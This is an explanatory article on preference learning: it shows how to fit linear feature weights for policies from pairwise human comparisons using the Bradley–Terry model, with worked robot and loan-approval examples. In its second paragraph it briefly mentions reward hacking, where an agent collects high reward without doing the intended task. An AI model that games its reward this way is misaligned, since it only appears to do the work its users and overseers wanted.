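# Learning a linear utility over policy features from pairwise human comparisons

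## Policies, comparisons and two ways to score them

Learning a linear utility over policy features is a technique from preference learning, the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. A computer program, called the learner, shows a person pairs of policies and records which policy in each pair the person prefers. It uses the answers to estimate how much the person values each of a few measurable properties, such as speed or safety. It can then score any policy for which those properties are known, including policies the person has never seen.

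The technique grew out of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Someone must first write the reward function, which is difficult to do well. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes one well-known failure, reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high reward without doing the intended task. A person who can't write a good reward function may still know which of two policies is better.

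### What a policy is

In each state, a policy π chooses an action or assigns a probability to each available action. For a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building, the state includes the robot's position, its speed and what is in front of it, and the actions are to speed up, brake or turn. One policy might take corners at full speed and brake hard whenever a door opens, while another moves slowly along the wall.

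Speed and smoothness (the absence of jolts), each measured from 0 to 1, describe much of how such policies behave. Numbers like these, which describe a whole policy, are called policy features. The feature map φ computes them for a policy π, and the feature vector f = φ(π) lists them, here with d = 2 entries. The reckless policy A has f = (0.9, 0.1), the compromise policy B has f = (0.6, 0.5), and the cautious policy C has f = (0.3, 0.9). None of the three beats another on both features, so the choice between them depends on what the person cares about.

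### Why people compare instead of giving numbers

Most people cannot put a number on how much each feature matters to them, especially for decisions that unfold over many steps. If they could, the weights would not have to be learned. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, imagine a traveller who gives scenery a weight of 3, traffic a weight of 2 and road surface a weight of 1. A route planner could compute the best policy directly from these weights.

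Asking for a grade per policy is not much better, because it is unclear what seven out of ten means for a delivery robot, or whether the same person would still give a seven after seeing a much better robot. A comparison needs no scale, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends the format for experiments that have no natural measuring scale. His interest came from sensory testing, where showing few samples at a time also keeps the tasters from tiring. The case for comparisons is stronger in robotics. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind, where the desired behaviour exists only at the level of the swarm. An expert can hardly write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can often still rank two attempts.

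The drawback of pairwise comparisons is that each answer carries at most one bit of information. It records which policy the person prefers, but not by how much. The strength of the preference can be recovered because the person answers inconsistently.

### Utility and the Bradley–Terry model

Utility is a number u(π) that expresses how much a person values a policy. If people always chose the policy with the higher utility, comparisons would reveal only which policy they value more, not by how much. But the psychologist Louis Thurstone based his theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) on the fact that an observer gives different judgments about the same pair on different occasions. The proportion of judgments each way measures the distance between the two items, so a pair that splits the answers 55 to 45 is much closer together than one that splits them 95 to 5.

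The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a formula. The probability that a person prefers policy π₁ to policy π₂ is

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [u(π₁) − u(π₂)])).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With β = 1, two policies of equal utility give a probability of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, a utility difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.135) = 0.88. The formula depends only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility would not change the probabilities.

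The parameter β sets the response noise, that is, how far the answers depart from the person's utility. Because β multiplies the difference, a larger β means more consistent answers:

| Utility difference | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either policy, and as β grows the probability of picking the better one approaches 1. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but labels β = 10 its "easy" noise regime and β = 50 its "hard" one. Under the formula these labels should be swapped, because a larger β means less noise. For a utility difference of 0.1, the probability of picking the better policy is 0.73 at β = 10 and 0.99 at β = 50.

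The size of β also means little until the scale of the utilities is fixed, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Shao and colleagues use this by letting the length of a person's weight vector vary, so that a longer vector represents a more discerning person. Their model of the answers differs from the basic Bradley–Terry model, which forces a choice. In theirs, the person reports the better policy if the utilities differ by more than a small threshold, and otherwise calls the two indistinguishable.

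Thurstone attributed the noise to the observer, whose impression of the same item fluctuates from one moment to the next. The economist Daniel McFadden built much of the modern theory of choice among distinct options. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), his approach treats each individual's choice as deterministic and attributes the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. The two interpretations lead to the same kind of formula, but they differ in what a low β would mean. It could mean that the person is distracted, or that the person is attentive but cares about something nobody has measured, such as how loud the robot is.

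A utility function also describes one person's preferences. In an example from Bradley's review, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooling their answers gives eight of twenty, which suggests a mild dislike that neither judge showed.

### One number per policy, or one weight per feature

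The formula takes utilities as given, and there are two ways to supply them.

The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own number, which Bradley calls the item's "worth", w. The probability of choosing item i over item j is wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), which is the logistic formula again, with w = exp(βu). For N policies, the worths are per-policy scores, and fixing their sum at 1 leaves N − 1 numbers to estimate.

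Such a table can also predict the results of comparisons nobody made. Bradley works through a taste test with four variations of one product and 372 judgments, in which nobody compared variation 3 with variation 4. Their fitted worths are 0.23 and 0.14, which give variation 3 a probability of about 0.62 of beating variation 4. The model can estimate this because tasters compared both with variations 1 and 2. Bradley requires that the comparisons leave no group of items cut off from the rest.

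A new policy violates the condition. It hasn't been compared with any other policy, so any score would fit the data equally well. A few more comparisons solve this when the set of policies is fixed, but it becomes a real obstacle when software can generate policies without limit, as in the work of Milani and colleagues. Their policies are decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no tests that end in an action), and an evolutionary algorithm keeps producing new trees by swapping branches and making random changes. Most systems that learn preferences rank things they cannot create on the spot, such as films or products, but here every round adds policies that have no comparisons yet.

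The alternative is to drop the table and give each feature a weight. The linear utility of a policy is

u(π) = θ·f = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ_d f_d,

where the weight vector θ holds one number per feature. Suppose that the person's true weights θ* are 2 for speed and 4 for smoothness (a learner would have to estimate them from the answers). Then the robot's policies score as follows, together with a policy D that a program has just generated and nobody has compared:

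| Policy | Speed | Smoothness | Utility θ*·f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

With β = 1, the person prefers B to A with probability 0.73 and C to A with probability 0.88. Policy D has a score as soon as someone computes its features. It scores the same as B, so the person prefers it to A with probability 0.73 and to C with probability 0.27. The weights also show that this person would give up 0.2 of speed for 0.1 of smoothness.

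That readability depends on the strong assumption that utility is linear in the features. Each extra tenth of speed then adds the same utility whether the robot is slow or fast, and however rough the ride is. Two policies with equal features also get equal utility, even if they differ in other ways. The accuracy of D's score therefore depends on the feature map, which has to capture everything that affects the person's choices.

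A well-known example of scoring an untried option from its attributes comes from transport planning. In the early 1970s, McFadden's team surveyed travellers in the San Francisco area and modelled how they chose between ways of getting to work, to forecast the use of BART, a rail system then under construction. McFadden recounts in ACCESS Magazine that the official forecast was about 15 percent of work trips, while his model predicted 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once the trains were running. The episode is therefore good evidence that attributes can be used to forecast demand for a new option, but weaker evidence that the individual weights were right, since errors in them can cancel.

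### Whole policies and single runs

A trajectory is one run of a policy, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that people compare trajectories most often in preference-based reinforcement learning, because an expert can look at a full run and judge how it turned out. But the same policy produces many different trajectories, since the corridors are busier on some days and the policy itself may act at random, so preferring one run to another is not the same as preferring the policy that produced it.

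Shao and colleagues show the gap with two policies. One produces good or bad trajectories at random, and the other always produces mediocre ones. Suppose a robot's erratic policy scores 0.9 on both features in half its runs and 0.1 on both in the rest, while its steady policy always scores 0.5 on both. With weights of 2 and 4, the erratic policy's runs have utilities of 5.4 and 0.6, against a constant 3.0 for the steady policy. A person who compares one run of each will favour the erratic policy with probability 0.92 if its run is good and 0.08 if it is bad, so the answer depends mostly on which run was drawn.

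Making many single-run comparisons would reduce the effect of luck, but counting wins can still mislead. Shao and colleagues describe a choice between two ways to get to the airport. The drive takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes one hour. The drive averages 54 minutes and wins 90 percent of single-run comparisons on time. If it took five hours instead of three when there was an accident, its average would rise to 66 minutes, worse than the subway, but it would still win 90 percent of the comparisons. A traveller with a plane to catch might prefer the subway in both versions, and only showing the whole spread of outcomes could reveal that preference.

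Akrour and colleagues define the utility of a policy as the expected utility of its runs. The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so if utility is linear and every policy feature is an average over runs, the same θ scores both runs and policies. The erratic and the steady robot then have the same feature vector, (0.5, 0.5), and the same utility, and a person who dislikes surprises would need a further feature for reliability. Other features have no counterpart in a single run. Milani and colleagues give two examples: the size of a decision tree, which is a property of the whole tree and cannot be split into limits on its parts, and fairness, which is generally measured across everything the policy does. For preferences about such properties, people should compare whole policies.

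### Origins

The mathematics is much older than its use on policies. Thurstone's law of 1927 assumed normally distributed impressions where the Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve, and Bradley notes that the two give very similar results in practice. Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the Bradley–Terry formula, in 1929, for chess competition, and Bradley and M. E. Terry proposed it in 1952 as a general model for paired comparisons. Features were added two decades later. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, drew on Thurstone and the psychologist Duncan Luce for a model in which utility depends on characteristics of the options, such as travel time and cost. In 1973 A. Springall made the logarithm of an item's worth a linear function of measured variables, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley-Terry model*, which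 is equivalent to a linear utility. Preferences entered reinforcement learning in 2011, when Cheng et al. (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, used them to improve policies from simulated runs and Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had an expert rank policies that a robot demonstrated. Akrour and colleagues already fitted a linear function of a behaviour vector, which recorded the share of time the robot spent in each of many clusters of sensor and motor readings, and they aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. The clusters were derived directly from the robot's log and did not have to be meaningful to a person. In 2025 Milani and colleagues, working with simulated users, chose features that a person can read, including a policy's reward and the depth of its decision tree.

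## Choosing and computing the features of a policy

A policy feature is only usable if a program can compute it, either from the policy itself or from what happens when the policy runs. Milani and colleagues use three kinds, which they call performance, structural and explanation features. Outcomes for groups of people make up a fourth kind. A bank that wants a decision tree for approving loans could use all four:

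| Kind | Example | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Average profit per application | Run the policy on many applications and average |
| Structure | Depth of the tree, or its number of leaves (end points) | Count the levels or the leaves |
| Explanation | Whether the tree tests the applicant's age (1 or 0) | Search the tree for a test on age |
| Group outcomes | Difference in approval rate between two groups | Run the policy on both groups and subtract |

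The program reads depth, number of leaves and whether age is used directly from the tree, so these values are exact. It can only estimate profit and the approval gap, because they depend on which applicants apply. Explanation features can be coarse. For example, the age feature is 1 whether a tree tests age first or only in a rarely visited branch.

Group outcomes need the most careful definition. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) lists demographic parity and equalised odds among the common measures. Demographic parity compares the approval rates of the groups. Equalised odds compares them separately among the people who would repay and among those who would not. Suppose 80 percent of group X and 60 percent of group Y would repay, and the policy approves three quarters of those who would repay in each group and nobody else. The approval rates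 are 60 and 45 percent, so the demographic parity gap is 0.15, while the equalised odds gap is zero. Chi, Shen and Dai (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that criteria designed for one-off decisions can have delayed and adverse effects when decisions are made in sequence. Their alternative, return parity, is met when the groups can expect about the same total reward over time.

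### Features that add up over steps

Many performance features are totals, such as the metres a robot covers or the number of jolts. Let r(s, a) be the list of d numbers that one step contributes when the robot takes action a in state s. If the person values each of them at a fixed rate, the reward for that step is θ·r(s, a). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed what this implies for a whole policy. They were learning from demonstrations and not from comparisons, but the derivation is the same. The value V(π) is the expected total reward of a run, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less:

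V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ θ·r(sₜ, aₜ)]

= E[θ·Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

= θ·E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

= θ·f.

The second line holds because θ is the same at every step, so it can move outside the sum. The third line moves θ outside the expectation, for the same reason that one θ can score both runs and policies. The remaining expectation is the feature vector f, the expected (discounted) total of each step feature.

For example, a delivery robot might find the corridor empty in 80 percent of its runs and cover 50 metres with one jolt in each of them. In the other 20 percent, it covers 30 metres with six jolts. Without discounting, the policy's feature vector is (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6) = (46, 2). With weights of 0.1 per metre and −1 per jolt, the policy's utility is 4.6 − 2 = 2.6. Scoring the runs first and then averaging gives the same result, because the two kinds of run have utilities of 4 and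 −3, and 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6.

Abbeel and Ng tested the idea in a driving simulator, where the step features recorded collisions, the distance to the nearest car and which of three lanes or two off-road areas the car was in. In the style they called "nice", the demonstrator spent about 60 percent of a two-minute drive in the right lane, 20 percent in the middle, 13 percent in the left and 7 percent off the road on the right. These shares of time are easy to read, which is a good reason to report a feature as an average per step instead of a total.

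When people compare whole runs, a designer can also skip the step features and define features of the run directly, for example by treating early and late steps differently. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note this option in *APReL*, which presents a software library for learning rewards from preferences.

### Features that do not add up over steps

Every feature in the derivation depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy is expected to make each transition between states. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected total for any step feature.

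No step-by-step reward can express a preference for smaller trees. For example, a tree might make the robot brake whenever a door opens. Adding a test of the battery level at that point, with "brake" on both branches, makes the tree larger, but the robot behaves exactly as before and collects the same reward at every step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a similar counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches.

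A fairness gap depends on behaviour, but it isn't a sum of contributions from each step. Suppose policy P delivers parcels only to the sales floor, which gives sales a reward of 1 and research 0, while policy Q does the reverse. Both have a gap of 1. Policy M flips a coin each morning and follows P or Q for the day. As Abbeel and Ng point out, the expected totals of such a mixture are the averages of those of its parts, so each floor expects 0.5 under M and the gap is 0. If the gap were a sum over steps, M's gap would also be the average of P's and Q's, which is 1. A step-by-step reward can't reproduce the ranking either. A person who cares only about the gap is indifferent between P and Q and prefers M to both, but any such reward that gives P and Q equal value must give M that same value.

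Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that a single step-by-step reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting of them. For instance, a single reward can't rank policies by their lowest reward unless the same reward is the lowest under every policy. The fairness gap has a similar exception. If sales does at least as well as research under every policy, the gap is the difference between two totals, which a step-by-step reward can express.

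These results concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate find that some reward always exists if the aim is only to make one chosen policy optimal, at least for policies that pick one fixed action in each state. They consider the ranking more important because in complex environments a learner rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. The same reason applies to pairwise comparisons, where a person mostly sees imperfect policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also gives algorithms that construct a step-by-step reward for a given task or correctly report that none exists.

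A linear utility over policy features avoids the problem, because each non-additive quantity can be an entry of f. Reliability can be included in the same way, using the standard deviation of what a policy earns. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has a higher mean, 5.5, but its standard deviation is also 5.5. With a weight of 1 on the mean and −0.2 on the standard deviation, the second policy scores 4.4 and the steady one scores 5. The drawback is that ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy step by step, cannot optimise such a utility directly.

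### Direction, overlap and number

For each feature, the designer has to decide whether more is better. Shao and colleagues allow only weights of zero or more, so a designer using their model would enter tree depth as, for example, 10 minus the depth. Milani and colleagues also need a direction for each feature to discard dominated policies. Where people may disagree about the direction, it is safer to let the weight take either sign. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated a "nasty" driving style that aimed to hit other cars, and their method gave collisions a weight of 0.23, against −0.08 for the nice style. If a feature is best at an intermediate value, such as a speed of 0.6, the designer should use the distance from that value, because a linear utility in speed itself would always favour one extreme.

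When features overlap, comparisons may not determine a unique set of weights. The five lane shares in the driving simulator always sum to 1, so adding 10 to all five lane weights raises the utility of every policy by 10 and changes no prediction. Comparisons can show how much better the right lane is than the left, but not the value of either. Dropping one lane's share and measuring the other lane weights relative to that lane removes the ambiguity.

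Depth and number of leaves overlap only partly. Suppose that in every pair a person sees, the deeper tree also has more leaves, by one standard unit each. Weights of (−2, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −2) then predict the same answers. But they give different scores, −2, −1 and 0, to a tree that is one unit deeper with the same number of leaves. The learner can show some trees that break the pattern, or the designer can drop one of the features. Picking the best policy for each feature in turn doesn't guarantee enough variety. Shao and colleagues construct a case in which those policies have linearly dependent feature vectors, although other policies would cover every direction.

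Features can also conflict because of the environment. In a simulation from *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), raising the minimum average reward for every group made the groups more equal but reduced the total reward. Equality and total reward then both belong in the list of features, since the person's answers show how much total reward they would give up for equality.

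Every additional feature adds a weight to learn. The number of comparisons that Shao and colleagues need grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid with 64 regions and one feature per region, where on average nine regions in ten had no reward. The method needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which regions mattered. They also note that one feature per state–action pair can represent any step-by-step reward, but a list that long would lose the main advantage of using features. Leaving out something the person cares about is also a problem, so the aim is a short list of features that each plausibly affect the choice and differ between the available policies.

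### Units and scaling

Milani and colleagues' features for CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, include reward, which ranges from 0 to 500, and whether the tree tests a certain input, which is recorded as 0 or 1. These ranges matter because the size of the numbers affects learning algorithms.

A common way to learn the weights is to adjust them after each answer. Milani and colleagues add α·(o − p)·(f₁ − f₂) to the weights, where α is the step size, o is 1 if the person chose the first policy and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's predicted probability that the person would choose the first policy. Suppose both weights start at 0, so p = 0.5, and α = 0.01. The person chooses a policy that earns 500 and tests the input over one that earns 0 and doesn't test it. The feature difference is (500, 1), so the new weights are 0.005 × (500, 1) = (2.5, 0.005). For this pair, reward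 now contributes 2.5 × 500 = 1,250 to the utility difference, and the input contributes 0.005. After this single answer, the model also predicts with near certainty that the person will choose any policy that earns 10 points more, because those points add 25 to the utility difference. Dividing α by 250,000 would reduce reward's contribution to 0.005, but the other weight would then hardly change. Dividing reward by 500 instead makes the feature difference (1, 1), so both weights become 0.005 and the two features contribute equally.

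Regularisation has the opposite bias. It penalises large weights to keep a few answers from pushing the estimates to extremes. If going from worst to best on either feature is worth 2 units of utility, the true weights are 0.004 per point of reward and 2 for the input. A ridge penalty grows with the square of each weight, so it is 250,000 times larger for the input.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, give formulas for linear regression with uncorrelated features that show the effect. With 40 observations, no noise and a ridge penalty of strength 10, the estimate is the true weight times 40v/(40v + 10), where v is the variance of the feature. The table assumes that rewards spread evenly over 0 to 500 and that half the trees test the input:

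| Scaling | Share of the reward weight that survives | Share of the input weight that survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.999% | 50% |
| Min–max (range becomes 0 to 1) | 25% | 50% |
| Standardisation (standard deviation becomes 1) | 80% | 80% |

The exact shares differ in logistic regression, which suits comparisons, but the pattern is the same. Min–max scaling removes the enormous imbalance but still favours the 0-or-1 feature, whose values all lie at the ends of the range. The choice of scaling can even determine which features appear to matter. Larsson and Wallin fitted one dataset with the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and can remove features. The five features with the largest weights under standardisation all had zero weight when they instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value.

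Standardising a feature means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean cancels in f₁ − f₂, so subtracting it does not affect comparisons. Dividing a learned weight by the same standard deviation (or by 500, in the earlier example) returns it to the original units. According to Larsson and Wallin, when nearly all trees have the same value of a 0-or-1 feature, standardisation protects its weight from a ridge penalty but makes the estimate more variable. For the lasso, they recommend dividing such a feature by its variance instead.

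The scale should stay fixed during learning. If the program recomputes the range each time it generates policies, one tree with 1,024 leaves can change the meaning of every weight on tree size. Units also affect how weights can be interpreted. Milani and colleagues describe a lender with weights of 0.3 for approval rate and 0.8 for fairness, and conclude that it prioritises fairness. Measuring approvals in percentage points would turn the 0.3 into 0.003 without changing the lender's preferences, so comparing weights this way is only sound when the features have comparable scales.

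### Features measured from a limited number of runs

Averaging a feature over n runs of a policy estimates its value with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The inequality behind Abbeel and Ng's guarantees gives a cautious estimate of the number of runs needed. For four features on a 0-to-1 scale, about 250 runs per policy bring all four estimates within 0.1 of the true values with 95 percent probability, and about 1,000 runs bring them within 0.05. Milani and colleagues found reward estimation to be one of the more computationally demanding parts of their system, and they let the program choose which policies to run again.

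The error typically shrinks the estimated weight. Some policies look better on the feature than they really are and others look worse, so the feature predicts the person's answers less well than the true values would. According to Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, purely random error in a single variable multiplies its weight by

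true variance / (true variance + error variance).

This is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression when the effect or the error is small. Suppose that the true average rewards of a set of policies have a standard deviation of 40, and that single runs of the same policy vary with a standard deviation of 100. The true variance is 1,600 and the error variance is 10,000/n:

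| Runs per policy | Error variance | Weight relative to its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.39 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.94 |

With 25 runs, a true weight of 2 on performance would be estimated at about 1.6. The weight on an exact feature such as depth does not shrink this way, so noisy measurement makes performance look less important relative to structure.

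Dividing the weight by the factor corrects for this. Nab and Groenwold applied this correction to the link between blood pressure and creatinine (a marker of kidney function) in pregnant women, where a single reading had a reliability of 0.6. The estimate rose from 1.18 to 2.04 per 10 mmHg, but its 95 percent confidence interval widened from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23. When more runs are feasible, they are better than this correction.

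Shrinkage isn't guaranteed with several features. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that measurement error only weakens effects as a common mistake. If deeper trees usually earn more reward, and the reward estimates are noisy, the learner may attribute part of the person's preference for reward to depth. Noise also biases estimated fairness gaps upward, because each gap is an absolute value. If each group's average has a standard error of 0.02, a perfectly fair policy will show an average gap of about 0.023.

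Whether the weights shrink also depends on what the person sees. They shrink if the person watches the robot and responds to its behaviour. They don't if the person chooses between two tables of estimated features, because the choice is then based on the estimates themselves, errors included. The chosen policy may still turn out worse than its table suggests.

### Who chooses the features

Designers know what they can compute and which properties vary between policies, but some informative features may be unavailable to them. For example, Akrour and colleagues worked without a simulator in 2011 and could not use features such as the robot's distance from its target. The bigger risk is that designers choose features because they are easy to measure.

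Asking the people affected can reveal features that specialists would leave out. According to *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), many features that the public considers important in allocating donor kidneys go beyond objective medical facts. Its experiments described patients by life expectancy and number of dependents. The interviewers in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) first asked participants an open question about which patient features should and should not count, then went through further features one by one. This order makes the researchers' list less likely to shape the answers. The interviewers then showed each participant two patients who differed only in two features the participant had called relevant.

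There is also a moral argument for involving stakeholders in the choice of features. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes work that builds stakeholders' values into a system so that its judgments agree with theirs. But people name concerns such as "fairness" rather than computations, so someone still has to choose between demographic parity, equalised odds and return parity. A sensible approach is for stakeholders to name the concerns and for designers to propose measures, which the stakeholders then check on example policies.

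Milani and colleagues suggest regulation, such as the EU AI Act, as another source. Legal requirements are public and apply whatever an individual user prefers. But a linear utility is a poor way to enforce them, because enough profit can always make up for a violation. If the law forbids testing an applicant's age, the bank should remove every tree that tests it before anyone compares policies, and use weights only for properties that people are free to trade off.

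## Estimating the weights from comparisons

Once every policy has a feature vector, each answer becomes one row of data containing the difference between the two policies' feature vectors and a record of which policy the person chose. The learner finds the weights that make the recorded answers most likely. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

### Comparisons as logistic regression

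Write x = f₁ − f₂ for the feature difference. With a linear utility, u(π₁) − u(π₂) = θ·f₁ − θ·f₂ = θ·x. Setting β = 1 for now, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

p = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x)).

Ordinary logistic regression also adds a constant, called the intercept, to θ·x. Here the intercept must be zero, because swapping the two policies changes x to −x and the two probabilities must still sum to 1. A nonzero intercept would also favour one of two identical policies. The exception is when the order of presentation matters. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the example of taste tests in which the item served first has an advantage. They multiply that item's worth by a constant γ, which is the same as adding an intercept of log γ.

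The per-policy table is a special case of this regression. It uses one indicator per item, which is 1 for that item and 0 for all others (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), so there are N weights to learn instead of d.

For m comparisons, let oᵢ be 1 if the person chose the first policy in comparison i and 0 otherwise. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the actual answers, and its logarithm is

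ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [oᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent once the weights are known. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) makes this assumption for a single decision-maker. The assumption fails if the person remembers earlier answers and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes the data look more informative than they are.

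The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that maximises ℓ. The derivative of log p with respect to θ·x is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p, so the gradient is

∇ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ (oᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ.

Each answer pulls the weights along its feature difference, and surprising answers pull harder. If the model gave the first policy a probability of 0.9, choosing it contributes only 0.1x, while rejecting it contributes −0.9x. At the maximum, the pulls cancel. The one-step update from the discussion of scaling is this gradient for a single answer, multiplied by the step size α:

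θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(o − p)x.

The maximum of ℓ is easy to find because −ℓ is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows this from the second derivatives. In any direction v, the curvature of −ℓ is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·xᵢ)², which is never negative. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives both options equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one option 99 percent, so answers that the model can already predict add little to the curvature.

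### A worked example

Take the delivery robot with its two features, speed and smoothness, and start from θ̂ = (0, 0) with α = 1. The learner shows a pair in which the first policy is 0.4 faster and 0.2 less smooth, so x = (0.4, −0.2). With zero weights, p = 0.5. The person picks the first policy, and the update gives

θ̂ = (0, 0) + (1 − 0.5) × (0.4, −0.2) = (0.2, −0.1).

In the next pair, the first policy is 0.3 slower and 0.5 smoother, so x = (−0.3, 0.5). Now θ̂·x = −0.06 − 0.05 = −0.11, which gives p = 0.473. The person picks the second policy, so o = 0 and

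θ̂ = (0.2, −0.1) + (0 − 0.473) × (−0.3, 0.5) ≈ (0.342, −0.336).

The estimate can predict the person's preference between a pair of policies they have never seen. If the first policy is 0.5 faster and 0.1 smoother than the second, θ̂·x = 0.171 − 0.034 = 0.137, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 0.534. A per-policy table with no comparisons for these two policies gives 0.5.

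Two answers are weak evidence, so the difference is small and the weights are uncertain. In both pairs the person chose the faster policy, which was also the rougher one, so the negative weight on smoothness doesn't mean that they dislike a smooth ride. Weights of 3 for speed and 1 for smoothness would also explain both choices, and the new prediction would then be 0.83. The estimated weights also depend slightly on the order of the answers, because a single pass of one-step updates only approximates the maximum likelihood estimate. Processing the two answers in reverse gives (0.339, −0.345).

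### Why consistent answers push the weights to infinity

The weights in this example never settle, however many times the updates are repeated. Weights of (1, −1) favour the chosen policy in both pairs and give the two answers a combined likelihood of 0.45. Weights of (5, −5) raise it to 0.94, and weights of (10, −10) to 0.997. The likelihood keeps approaching 1 as the weights grow, so no finite weights maximise it. Meanwhile, the prediction for the new pair rises to 0.98, even though it is based on only two answers.

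Statisticians call this complete separation, meaning that some weight vector favours the chosen policy in every comparison. There is also no finite maximum under quasi-complete separation, where the vector gives equal utility to the policies in some pairs and favours the chosen one in the rest. Separation is common early in learning. It is certain, whatever the person answers, if there are no more answers than features and the feature differences are linearly independent. Butler and Whelan warn that when an iterative fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates are infinite, and they recommend checking for this before running the procedure.

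A contradictory answer can make the estimate finite. Suppose the person next prefers a policy that is 0.35 slower and 0.35 smoother than its rival. No weights give the chosen policy the higher utility in all three pairs, because this feature difference is the negative of the average of the other two. The maximum likelihood estimate is now (1.49, −0.50), which gives each of the first two answers a probability of 2/3 and the contradictory one 1/3.

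Per-policy scores need much more data than feature weights before their estimates are finite. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, explain that an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. The comparisons also have to connect all the items, as they did in Bradley's taste test. If the three pairs in the example involve six different policies, each winner has won its only comparison and the pairs are not connected to each other, but the two feature weights already have finite estimates.

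Regularisation avoids infinite weights without waiting for a contradiction. A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)(θ₁² + … + θ_d²) from the log-likelihood, so the weights only grow as long as the better fit outweighs the penalty. For the two consistent answers, the penalised estimates are:

| Penalty λ | Estimate θ̂ | Prediction for the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.31, −0.31) | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | (1.71, −1.60) | 0.67 |
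| 0.01 | (4.36, −3.64) | 0.86 |
| 0 | infinite | approaches 1 |

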